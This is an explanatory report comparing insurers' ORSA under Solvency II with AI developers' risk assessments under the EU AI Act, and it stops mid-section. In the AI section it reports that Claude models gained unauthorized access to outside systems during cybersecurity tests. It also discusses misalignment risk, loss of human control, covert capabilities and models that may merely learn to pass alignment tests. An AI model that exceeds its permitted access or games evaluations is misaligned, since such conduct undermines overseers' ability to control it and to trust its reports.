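# Consequences of deficient risk self-assessments under Solvency II and the EU AI Act

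## What are the two risk self-assessments, and what makes one deficient?

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurance companies, is based on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) and has applied since January 2016. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under both laws, firms assess their own risks and a public supervisor checks the result. Insurers carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). Companies that develop the most capable AI models must assess the large-scale risks of those models, and most of the big developers have agreed to submit the assessment to the European Commission in a document called a Model Report.

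Self-assessment appeals to lawmakers because a firm knows more about its own business than any official does. An insurer has its own contracts and claims records, and an AI developer has its training data, test results and internal logs. But the firm also has an interest in the result, and its assessment may be careless, mistaken, incomplete or misleading. If so, a supervisor under Solvency II can order the insurer to correct the defect, or can raise the capital it must hold. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, test its model, restrict the model's availability and impose fines.

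### The insurer's assessment

Insurers collect premiums first and pay claims later, sometimes decades later, and policyholders lose out if the money has gone by then. Solvency II guards against this by comparing an insurer's own funds with its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Own funds are the capital the insurer has available, broadly its assets minus its liabilities, plus some kinds of debt whose holders rank behind policyholders. The SCR is the capital it must hold, set at the 99.5% value-at-risk of own funds over one year, which is a loss the insurer should exceed in no more than one year in 200.

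Most insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula laid down in EU law, while some use an internal model of their own with the supervisor's approval. The standard formula has a separate charge for each type of risk and combines the charges as follows:

Basic SCR = √( Σ ρᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ )

Here SCRᵢ is the charge for risk i, ρᵢⱼ is the prescribed correlation between risks i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Take an insurer with a charge of €60 million for market risk (a fall in the value of its investments) and €80 million for non-life underwriting risk (unexpectedly high claims on policies such as house insurance). The prescribed correlation between these two is 0.25, so the combined figure is √(60² + 80² + 2 × 0.25 × 60 × 80), or about €111 million. This is well below the sum of the two charges, €140 million, because large losses from both risks seldom occur in the same year.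 The example leaves out the charge for operational risk and some adjustments, which would follow. If the insurer has own funds of €150 million, it covers its SCR about 1.35 times.

The ORSA exists partly because the formula's numbers suit a typical European insurer but may be a poor fit for a particular one. Another concern was that the regime before Solvency II gave insurers no incentive to measure and manage their risks properly, as the insurance stakeholder group that advises the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors) complained.

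Article 45 of the directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires every insurer to assess three things. One is its overall solvency needs, given its specific risk profile, approved risk limits and business strategy. A more detailed provision, set out in EIOPA's *Overall solvency needs*, requires this assessment to be forward-looking. The insurer must consider the risks it faces or could face, including those that a change of strategy or an economic downturn would bring, and the quality of the capital that would cover them. EIOPA (2013) warned in its early guidance that an insurer cannot simply assume that the regulatory capital requirement is adequate for its own business.

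The insurer must also assess whether it continuously meets its capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions, the money it sets aside for claims it expects to pay. If an insurer meets the SCR on its reporting date but would drop below it after an ordinary fall in share prices, that problem belongs in this part of the ORSA.

Finally, the insurer has to assess how far its risk profile deviates from the assumptions behind the SCR. Suppose the insurer in the example has invested heavily in property in the same river valley where it insures houses against flooding. One flood would then reduce its assets and increase its liabilities, so a correlation of 0.25 is too low. With a correlation of 0.75, the combined figure rises from €111 million to about €131 million, and the insurer's own funds cover it only 1.14 times. The insurer should report this deviation, but neither the report nor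 a high estimate of its own needs automatically raises the SCR. Under Article 45, the ORSA does not serve to calculate a capital requirement, and the supervisor would have to make a separate decision to impose a capital add-on on such grounds. An amending directive, which member states must apply from January 2027, adds topics to the ORSA, including macroeconomic developments and climate scenarios.

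An insurer's directors are the first to read its ORSA, and they must take it into account in strategic decisions such as entering a new market. The insurer repeats the assessment regularly, in practice at least once a year, and without delay after any significant change in its risk profile. It sends a report to its national supervisor (BaFin in Germany, for example) within two weeks of finishing. Policyholders and investors instead get an annual public document, in which the insurer describes how it carries out the ORSA but does not have to disclose the findings.

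Supervisors have deliberately left the method to the insurer. EIOPA gave insurers the most flexibility in assessing their overall solvency needs, because that analysis is the insurer's own, and had more specific expectations for the other two parts of the assessment. A supervisor who doubts an insurer's view of its overall needs therefore has no standard answer to compare it with.

### The AI developer's assessment

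The AI Act's counterpart covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. A model falls into the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which is legally presumed once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that such capabilities make possible, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights.

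Under Article 55, the provider (the company that places the model on the EU market) has four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and to document this;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
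- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

An ORSA concerns losses to the insurer itself, which reach policyholders only if the insurer runs short of money, whereas an assessment under Article 55 concerns harm to people outside the company. Article 55 assessments also have no equivalent of the SCR, because EU law sets no probability of catastrophe above which a model is too dangerous to release, and no formula for calculating one.

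Article 55 is short, and the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and identifies Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Other providers have to demonstrate it by other adequate means and, according to Christoph, can expect more requests for information.

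The Code's chapter on safety and security implements the duty to assess risks through two kinds of document. The first is a safety and security framework, a standing document that describes how the provider manages systemic risk across all its models. It states when the provider will evaluate a model, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will apply at each level and who is responsible. The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

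The second document is the Model Report, which applies the framework to one model. The provider describes the model, the risks it identified, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, and the public sees at most a summary. The provider must update the report when there is reason to think the justification has been materially undermined, and normally does so at least every six months for its most capable models.

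### Four cases

A self-assessment can disappoint a supervisor for quite different reasons. The table separates four cases, with an invented example from each industry.

| Case | What the firm did | Insurer | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: careless | Omitted a material risk because nobody looked for it | Never checked how many of its insured houses stand on one flood plain | Never tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks |
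| B: diligent but mistaken | Looked properly and got the wrong answer | Modelled the flood plain with the best available maps, which understate the water level | Tested the model with the best known methods, and users later drew out abilities that the testers had missed |
| C: concealing | Knew of a risk and hid it | Deleted the flood results before sending the ORSA to its supervisor | Left a failed safety test out of the Model Report |
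| D: sound but alarming | Found a serious risk and reported it honestly | Reported that a severe flood would exhaust its own funds | Reported that the model can give real help to attackers and that its safeguards often fail |

The assessments in cases A, B and C are deficient, although the firm is much less to blame in case B than in case C. The assessment in case D is not deficient, but the supervisor may still have to act because of the flood risk or the model itself, by pressing the insurer to buy reinsurance or requiring the developer to strengthen its safeguards. It is easy to mistake an honest assessment of a serious danger for a deficient one, because it reads as more alarming than an assessment that omits the danger.

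Cases A, B and C can look identical to a supervisor first reading the document, because the same flood risk is missing or understated in each. They differ in what the firm's staff knew and did. The evidence for that is in emails, board minutes, test logs and earlier drafts, which the supervisor does not have until it asks for them or inspects the firm.

A ruinous loss does not prove that the assessment was deficient either. Suppose that 1,000 insurers all calculate their SCR perfectly. On average, five of them will still lose more than that amount in a given year, since the SCR is only meant to suffice in 199 years out of 200. A supervisor looking at one of these five might suspect an error where there was none.

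The uncertainty is greater for AI models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on the tests. Without an accepted method, it is difficult to say what a diligent provider would have found, so distinguishing case A from case B requires judgment.

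Two disclosures by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show the difficulty. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company revealed that its contractors' chats had lacked bioweapon filters for eleven months, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If so, the February verdict was not concealment. Whether it was careless or an honest mistake depends on what checks Anthropic had made on the filters, which an outsider cannot easily find out. The August disclosure is closer to case D.

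The other disclosure concerns cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It had used an AI agent for the scan, partly to disclose quickly, and the scan missed a set of relevant transcripts. In August, Anthropic came across these while preparing material for an outside evaluator and found a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A charitable supervisor would put the first scan in case B because Anthropic looked in earnest and corrected itself, though a stricter one might ask why Anthropic didn't run the wider search first, since it took only weeks.

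### An outside review of one AI developer's assessment

Model Reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders have little chance to judge them. The nearest public equivalent is the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes under its own safety policy. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, 2026. In one section, Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims its developers would reject.

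Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through the reasoning. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part it considers the probability that the misalignment occurs (p), the expected harm if it does (h) and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent (u), so that

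risk = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

Anthropic argues about these factors using phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Its claims implied a very low overall risk, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz accepts the equation as true by definition but doubts it is very useful, since he does not know how anyone would add up the harms in practice.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a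 higher risk. This criticism is serious because Anthropic plans to repeat the self-assessment. As models become more capable, the main reason for the low rating will weaken, and a method that cannot detect the change could keep producing the same rating.

METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring means a larger u in the equation above. Case C concerns a risk that a firm hides from its supervisor, so withholding the examples from the public does not fall under it, and a company may have good security reasons not to publicize the gaps in its monitoring.

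METR is a private body with no powers under the AI Act, and it examined a voluntary report without applying Article 55 or the Code of Practice. Its review was therefore not a finding that Anthropic had broken the law. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight because they relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

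The findings do not fit neatly into a single case. Anthropic did look for the risk and listed weaknesses in its own argument, including the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which counts against carelessness. No one had shown its conclusion to be wrong either. The assessment was incomplete because its evidence could not support as much confidence as readers would want. A self-assessment can be deficient in this way even when its conclusion is right, as METR (2026) had found in May when it reviewed another section of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, on the danger that a model might automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey and had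 counted one missing answer as a "no".

How much a reviewer can find also depends on access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

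## How do insurance supervisors respond to a weak ORSA?

A national insurance supervisor that finds an ORSA weak can question the insurer, inspect its offices and order it to correct the defect. The few published cases about ORSA defects ended with such orders. Fines have mostly followed other failures, such as reporting wrong figures. METR, by contrast, could publish its criticism of Anthropic's Risk Report but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

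### From the report to the order

Under Article 36 of the Solvency II Directive, supervisors must regularly review every insurer. This supervisory review process covers the risks the insurer faces and its ability to assess them. A supervisor can therefore object to an ORSA solely because its method is poor.

The insurer in the earlier example insures houses in a river valley and has invested heavily in property there. Suppose its ORSA puts its overall solvency needs at €111 million, exactly equal to its SCR, and states without explanation that the standard formula suits its business.

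The supervisor first checks whether the report is complete. The European Commission's detailed rules require the insurer to state its methods and main assumptions and compare its overall needs with its regulatory capital requirements and own funds. If the insurer's risk profile differs significantly from the formula's assumptions, it must also estimate how much risk the SCR leaves out. The river-valley insurer's report is incomplete because it gives a number without explaining the method used to calculate it.

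The supervisor then compares the report with what it already knows, such as data on the insurer's investments and premiums. Speaking for EIOPA, Zweimueller (2018) told Irish actuaries in *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* that the ORSA is part of this wider review and may prompt further analysis. She expected supervisors to have a view of the insurer's growth targets and forecasts, and of whether it could raise capital or buy more reinsurance in a crisis.

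If doubts remain, the supervisor questions the insurer. The insurer might reply that the formula overstates its market risk by €20 million, and that this makes up for the flood risk the formula understates. A number of German insurers reasoned this way, according to BaFin's *ORSA Reports* (2017). BaFin accepts such offsetting only under narrow conditions. If an insurer gives no plausible grounds for it, BaFin can demand more evidence or disregard the offsetting. Otherwise an insurer could excuse a known gap by claiming to be cautious elsewhere.

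If correspondence leaves doubts, Article 34 allows supervisors to inspect the insurer's premises. Inspectors can read board minutes and earlier drafts of the ORSA and interview the head of risk management. An inspection is the supervisor's best chance to find out whether the insurer overlooked the flood risk, misjudged it or hid it.

After the inspection, the supervisor sets out its findings, and the insurer can normally comment before the supervisor issues any order. Under Article 36, supervisors must have the power to make insurers remedy the weaknesses they find. To improve the quality of the assessment without dictating its result, a remediation order might require the river-valley insurer to calculate its combined loss from a severe flood, present the figure to its board and submit a revised ORSA by June 30.

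Finally, the supervisor checks that the insurer has complied, for instance by reading the next ORSA or inspecting again. It can also discourage delay with a capital add-on. According to Erhvervsankenævnet's *Kendelse af 3. februar 2022* (2022), a Danish appeal ruling, the country's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, backed governance orders of July 2019 with an add-on that was to last until it judged that the insurer had complied.

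Inspections in Denmark commonly result in orders. Finanstilsynet's *Tilsynsindsatser 2025* reports 501 orders in 2025 and 721 in 2024, about four for every inspection begun in each year. These totals are not limited to insurers' ORSAs. Because orders are so common, receiving one probably carries little stigma.

### What else can a supervisor require?

Article 34 of Solvency II gives supervisors broad powers. They can take preventive and corrective measures, including financial ones, against an insurer and its individual directors. They can also demand information, require the insurer to run stress tests, and extend their inquiries to companies that do outsourced work for it. They must act promptly and proportionately, so a supervisor could hardly justify dismissing a chief executive because an ORSA omitted one scenario.

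Article 41 also lets supervisors require improvements in an insurer's system of governance, which includes the ORSA and four key functions (risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial). For example, the supervisor can require an insurer to strengthen its risk management function if the ORSA is poor because that function has too few people, or require the directors to take an active part in the ORSA if they signed the report without discussing it.

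Directors and heads of key functions must also be "fit and proper", meaning competent and of good repute. National laws give supervisors various ways to warn, remove or ban those who are not. In December 2025, Ireland's central bank disqualified Philip Smith, a former chief executive of RSA Insurance Ireland, for his part in the company's failure to maintain its technical reserves. The case did not concern an ORSA. The bank found no evidence of actual loss to policyholders, according to its *Public statement relating to Enforcement Action*. It considered that Smith's conduct also merited a penalty of €120,000, but Irish law forbids a fine likely to make a person bankrupt.

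A supervisor that doubts an insurer's account of its risks can seek an independent review. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, can require a firm to provide a report by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Supervisors can also restrict new business under their general powers and national law, for instance when an insurer is growing faster than its risk management can handle.

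As a last resort, supervisors can withdraw an insurer's authorization under Article 144 if the insurer fails seriously in its obligations or no longer meets the conditions for its license. They must do so only if the insurer falls below the Minimum Capital Requirement, normally 25% to 45% of the SCR, and either has no adequate rescue plan or fails to carry it out within three months. A poor ORSA could at most be a ground for discretionary withdrawal, and one bad report would rarely be serious enough. The case would be stronger against an insurer that had ignored several orders or repeatedly misled its supervisor.

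The directive leaves fines to national law, and the amounts and procedures differ between countries. In Ireland, the maximum for a firm is €10 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is greater. France's supervisor, the ACPR, has a separate sanctions committee. The ACPR's *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026) covers the committee's decisions in their own chapter, apart from day-to-day supervisory measures. *BaFin Gains Expanded Supervisory Powers* (Wismann, 2026) reports that a law announced in March 2026 gave Germany's supervisor, BaFin, wider powers. The same defect could therefore bring a fine in one country and only an order in another.

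### What do supervisors find wrong with ORSAs?

EIOPA (2017) reviewed national supervisors' first experiences with the ORSA, up to the end of 2016. Most insurers had made good progress, but according to Zweimueller's summary of the findings, boards were not involved enough and stress tests needed improvement. Insurers sometimes left out potential risks, often failed to connect risks to their business model and to what management would do about them, and relied too heavily on the standard formula. Zweimueller's closing advice to insurers included showing how they manage risks rather than hiding them.

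BaFin found similar weaknesses in Germany and was particularly concerned about old data. Many insurers carried out the ORSA late in the year but used figures from the previous year's annual accounts. An insurer that assesses its risks in November with figures from the previous December could miss most of a year's market losses. Some insurers looked less than three years ahead, which BaFin called unacceptable. Many insurers stated in their reports that senior management had fulfilled its role but gave no details.

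BaFin had also received few of the extra ORSAs that insurers must carry out after a material change in their risk profile. It reminded insurers to report the results even if the suspected change had not occurred. There may have been few such changes, or some insurers may not have been looking for them.

Neither review gives the number of insurers with each defect. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish supervisor, gives some figures in *Försäkringsföretagens egna risk- och solvensbedömningar* (2019). It sent a questionnaire to 31 life and non-life insurers of various sizes, visited three of them and compared the answers with what it had seen in ORSA reports.

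| What the insurers told Finansinspektionen | Insurers (of 31) |
|---|---|
| A key function, usually internal audit, had reviewed the ORSA process | 27 |
| The overall solvency needs took account of risks outside the SCR | 20 |
| The calculation used some methods or assumptions that differed from those of the SCR | 18 |
| An outside party did some or all of the ORSA work | 11 |
| The insurer had defined what counts as a significant deviation from the SCR's assumptions | 9 |
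| The overall solvency needs equaled the standard-formula SCR | 7 |

All 31 insurers said they had based their overall solvency needs on their own risk profile. But when Finansinspektionen read the reports, many insurers appeared to have started from the SCR calculation, and often they had not quantified their overall needs. The answers in the table are also self-reported, so the true picture may be worse.

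Finansinspektionen did not object to a figure close to the SCR if a proper analysis supported it. The seven insurers in the last row may each have had such an analysis. But insurers also commonly put their needs at a fixed percentage of the SCR, such as 120%, usually without explaining why. This method would give the river-valley insurer €133 million, which is very close to the €131 million it would get by taking the flood risk into account. The match is a coincidence, though, and its board would still not know about the flood risk.

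Many insurers also wrote at length about why the formula was suitable but said little about how they differed from its assumptions. Finansinspektionen thought most Swedish insurers probably did differ, significantly or not. An ORSA that finds no differences should therefore raise suspicion. Finansinspektionen added that identifying differences does not automatically lead to further action against the insurer. Without this assurance, insurers may fear that candor will lead to a capital add-on.

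### Climate change in the ORSA

In 2021, EIOPA asked insurers with material climate risks to include at least two long-term scenarios in their ORSAs, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it goes well beyond that. EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise* (2025) found that by 2024, unlike in 2021, most insurers in the sample used climate scenarios, and many had begun to calculate the financial effects. Insurers still struggled to find good data and to look beyond their usual planning period.

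EIOPA also compared results between countries and found several cases where insurers in countries with comparable exposures had reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. It suspected that differences in risk did not fully explain this, and that insurers were using different thresholds and methods or were less ambitious in some places. It asked national supervisors to follow up. Such comparisons are useful because a supervisor can make them without knowing what went on inside any firm, but they cannot show which insurer is wrong or reveal a mistake that all insurers share.

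The sample covered about 85% of the market but only about 26% of insurers. Most of the insurers left out are small, and EIOPA's first review had already found that small insurers needed to do more work on their ORSA processes. A typical insurer's climate analysis may therefore be weaker than the findings suggest. EIOPA's priorities for 2026, as summarized in Mondaq's *EIOPA 2026 priorities*, include the credibility of climate scenarios in the ORSA and whether risk functions have enough expertise and resources.

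National authorities remain responsible for day-to-day supervision. EIOPA (2026) reports ten country visits in 2025, three of them on prudential topics such as capital and risk management. It took part in 33 of the 60 colleges in which supervisors of cross-border insurance groups cooperate, but in only three joint on-site inspections.

### Published orders and fines

In June 2025, the Danish financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, inspected DSV Insurance, which is a subsidiary of the transport company DSV and insures cargo, carriers' liability, credit, buildings and warehouses. According to the supervisor's report, *Redegørelse om inspektion i DSV Insurance A/S*, the board's ORSA for 2024 left out material risks, including IT security, compliance and climate risks, and did not state the insurer's overall solvency needs. Finanstilsynet ordered the company to cover all material risks in its ORSA.

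The inspectors also found problems outside the ORSA. Several board policies lacked essential rules, for example on reinsurance and the maximum sum insured, and the internal audit function had to draw up a plan covering all identified risks. Finanstilsynet issued so many significant orders about the actuarial function that it added another to make the function effective as a whole. A poor ORSA can therefore be a sign of generally weak governance, although Finanstilsynet did not say that one had caused the other.

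DSV Insurance (2026) replied in January that it had complied with the orders before it received the inspection report. It said many of them concerned updating and documentation and had no material effect on its insurance operations, and that the inspection had not significantly affected its technical provisions or solvency. The orders therefore placed little burden on the insurer, and they seem to have led to quick improvements. Finanstilsynet described the ORSA's deficiencies but not their cause, which did not matter for the order, since it could have given the same instruction to an insurer that had been careless, made a mistake or hidden the risks.

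The other Danish case concerned the insurer Privatsikring, whose operational risk, including IT risk, was higher than usual at the time. Finanstilsynet found that the board's ORSA did not consider whether this made the company riskier than the standard formula assumes. The formula estimates operational risk mainly from the volume of premiums and technical provisions, so the capital charge does not rise when an insurer's computer systems deteriorate. Insurers are meant to catch such problems in the ORSA. Finanstilsynet ordered Privatsikring to pay sufficient attention to the difference between its own risks and the formula's assumptions.

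Fines have been larger in Ireland and Britain, but for wider failures of risk management, governance or reporting. The Central Bank of Ireland fined AXA Life Europe €3.64 million (*Enforcement Action*, 2022). This Irish insurer had sold about 350,000 savings policies in Germany with a guarantee from its parent company. The guarantee could end under certain conditions, but the documents for some 25,500 policies did not make those conditions clear. BaFin had warned the insurer about this wording in 2006. The company changed the documents for policies sold from 2008, but for 13 years it had no effective process to identify and manage the risk from documents it had already issued.

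In February 2019, the company told the Central Bank of Ireland that its policy documents made the conditions of the guarantee clear wherever they mentioned it. The bank asked for a sample of the 2006 documents and found that some did not. The company commissioned an independent review only after this, and the review established the numbers. The bank called the failure to deal with the old policies reckless, but did not accuse the company of deliberately hiding anything. It set the fine at €5.2 million and reduced it by 30% for early settlement. The company admitted three breaches, two of which concerned conflicts of interest.

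After Britain left the EU, the PRA fined the London branch of Barents Reinsurance, a Luxembourg company, £1.785 million, after a 30% discount. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes a branch that brought in about 70% of the company's business but for much of the period had no formal governance of its own in the UK. Management had left some internal audit recommendations outstanding for years. The branch also submitted one regulatory report ten months late, and only after the PRA asked for it. A skilled person's review in 2023 found further weaknesses, which the branch had begun to correct. The PRA imposed the fine even though, apart from the late reports, the failings had not caused any risk to materialize. By then the branch had stopped taking new business and was winding down.

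More recent British fines concern inaccurate figures. The PRA fined the UK branch of the German insurer HDI Global £4.165 million for repeatedly misreporting how much its customers could claim from Britain's compensation scheme if it failed (*Final Notice*, 2026). The branch reported £20 million for one year when the correct figure was £196 million. The PRA uses such figures to decide how closely to supervise a branch and how much business it is comfortable with the branch doing. Earlier, in March 2026, the PRA fined U K Insurance £10.625 million for errors in its prudential reporting.

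Supervisors can punish wrong figures more easily than weak judgments. The PRA could compare HDI Global's figures with corrected ones and point to the rules that the branch had failed to consult. An ORSA contains estimates of what might happen, and the insurer chooses its own method for much of it. A supervisor would have to show that the insurer's judgment was unreasonable at the time to justify a fine, but only has to identify something missing or inadequate to justify an order. This probably explains part of the pattern, although there are too few cases to be sure.

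### Why are so few cases public?

Published decisions that name the ORSA are rare mainly because insurance supervision is confidential. Article 64 of the directive binds supervisors' staff and their outside experts to professional secrecy. They may generally disclose confidential information only in a form that does not identify individual insurers. Secrecy protects business plans and customers, and may make insurers more willing to put unwelcome findings in writing. Disclosure could also do harm, since policyholders who read that their life insurer fears a severe loss might cancel their policies and make that loss more likely.

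National law allows supervisors to publish some formal measures. According to BaFin's *Publication of measures* (2016), the German supervisor publishes certain measures and fines to show the industry what counts as a breach. It withholds the firm's name in some circumstances, for instance if naming it would cause disproportionate damage. Publication can also come months after the measure. BaFin's *SIGNAL IDUNA Lebensversicherung a.G* (2023) reports that the supervisor ordered the life insurer to fix its deficient IT infrastructure and imposed a capital add-on in May 2023. The orders became final on November 13, and BaFin announced them two weeks later.

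Danish law requires financial firms to publish Finanstilsynet's account of an inspection, so even a modest order to DSV Insurance is public. The prominence of Danish cases therefore does not mean that Danish ORSAs are worse. Where supervisors handle similar defects by private letter, outsiders cannot tell how many insurers received one or whether they complied.

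## When does a weak ORSA raise an insurer's capital requirement?

A weak ORSA raises an insurer's capital requirement only if the supervisor imposes a capital add-on. The ORSA sets no capital requirement, and Article 45(7) of the Solvency II Directive allows changes to the SCR only under Article 37 and a few provisions on insurance groups. An ORSA that is late, vague or copied from the year before therefore does not automatically increase the capital an insurer must hold. Supervisors rarely impose add-ons. At the end of 2020, only nine insurers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had one.

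### The four grounds

Article 37, reproduced in EIOPA's *Capital add-on*, allows a supervisor to set an add-on "in exceptional circumstances". The supervisor must first review the insurer and must state the reasons for its decision. The article lists four grounds for an add-on.

| Ground | What the supervisor must conclude | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Standard formula | The insurer's risk profile deviates significantly from the formula's assumptions | Requiring an internal model is inappropriate or has not worked, or the insurer is still developing one |
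| (b) Internal model | The risk profile deviates significantly from the model's assumptions, because the model does not capture some quantifiable risks well enough | The insurer has failed to adapt the model within an appropriate time |
| (c) Governance | The system of governance deviates significantly from the directive's standards | The insurer cannot manage its risks properly as a result, and other measures are unlikely to put this right in time |
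| (d) Long-term adjustments | The risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions behind an adjustment the insurer uses | If the adjustment needed approval, the deviation is temporary and does not justify withdrawing it |

Ground (d) mainly concerns life insurers. Some are allowed to discount future claims at a higher interest rate than usual, which makes their liabilities look smaller, and some are allowed to phase in the Solvency II valuation rules over several years. These concessions rest on assumptions about the insurer's assets and liabilities that may not hold.

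A weak ORSA can lead to an add-on in two ways. If it missed a risk that the formula or the insurer's model also understates, the supervisor can correct the SCR under ground (a) or (b). The ORSA is also one of the directive's governance requirements, so a weak one itself departs from the standards in ground (c).

The distinction matters for the four cases in the first section. An insurer that studied the flood plain diligently but got the wrong answer, or one that found the problem and reported it honestly, may have good governance. The formula could still be wrong for either insurer, so ground (a) may apply. Carelessness or concealment could also support a governance add-on, because in either case the insurer's system for identifying and reporting risks has failed.

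*EIOPA Publishes First Report on the Use of Capital Add-ons* (2018), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, cites a recital of the directive that treats capital add-ons as a last resort. In a report on add-ons, EIOPA advised supervisors to consider one when other measures have failed, are unlikely to succeed or are not feasible. It also said that "exceptional" refers to the individual insurer's situation, not to the number of add-ons in a country, so a supervisor that has already imposed several can impose another.

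### How large must the gap be?

The detailed rules are in Articles 276 to 287 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014). For grounds (a) and (b), the supervisor recalculates the SCR so that it reflects the insurer's actual risks and again covers a one-in-200-year loss. The add-on is the difference:

Add-on = modified SCR − SCR as calculated

Both figures leave out any other add-on. The size of the difference also helps to decide whether the deviation is significant:

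- If the modified SCR is at least 15% higher, the supervisor must conclude that the deviation is significant.
- If it is at least 10% but less than 15% higher, the supervisor must reach the same conclusion unless it has strong evidence to the contrary.
- If it is less than 10% higher, there is no presumption and the supervisor has to weigh the circumstances.

The circumstances include the nature and size of the deviation, how long it will last, how sensitive the assumptions are, and how likely and severe any harm to policyholders would be.

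For the river-valley insurer, the outcome depends on the correlation between its investment losses and its insurance losses. The formula assumes 0.25, but if the true correlation is 0.5, the capital requirement rises from €111 million to about €122 million. That 9% increase is just below the lower threshold. At 0.6 the increase is about 13%, and the insurer would need strong evidence that the difference is not significant. At 0.75 it is about 18%, and the supervisor must treat the difference as significant. The add-on would then be about €20 million. A few floods are not enough to measure the correlation precisely, so much of the argument between the insurer and its supervisor is likely to be about its value.

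Even if the deviation is significant, the supervisor must normally consider requiring an internal model before raising the capital requirement. The European Commission treats requiring a model as inappropriate if, for example, developing it would cost too much relative to the deviation. This could well apply to a small insurer with a €20 million deviation. Requiring a model counts as ineffective if the insurer never develops one or develops one that does not meet the conditions for approval.

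To calculate the modified SCR, the supervisor first changes the formula's assumptions and parameters, such as the correlation in this example. If that does not work, it can use another recognized actuarial or statistical method. It may compare the insurer with others with similar risk profiles only if such methods are also inadequate, and it must keep the other insurers' data confidential.

Some German insurers argued to BaFin that the formula overstated one risk and so made up for understating another. The rules also restrict this defense. Suppose the river-valley insurer is right that its market risk charge should be €40 million, not €60 million. With a correlation of 0.75, its modified SCR would be only about €113 million, and the add-on would nearly disappear. But the supervisor may accept the lower charge only if sound methods and data exist to calculate the reduction, insurer-specific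 parameters or an internal model would be inappropriate for handling the matter, and the resulting SCR still covers a one-in-200-year loss. Merely stating in the ORSA that the errors cancel out would not meet these conditions.

The add-on under ground (d) is calculated differently because correcting an adjustment changes the value of the liabilities and therefore the insurer's own funds. It is the rise in the SCR plus the fall in own funds. For example, if the correction would raise the SCR by €5 million and cut own funds by €8 million, the add-on is €13 million.

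### When is bad governance enough?

A governance add-on requires three findings, and no percentage threshold applies to any of them.

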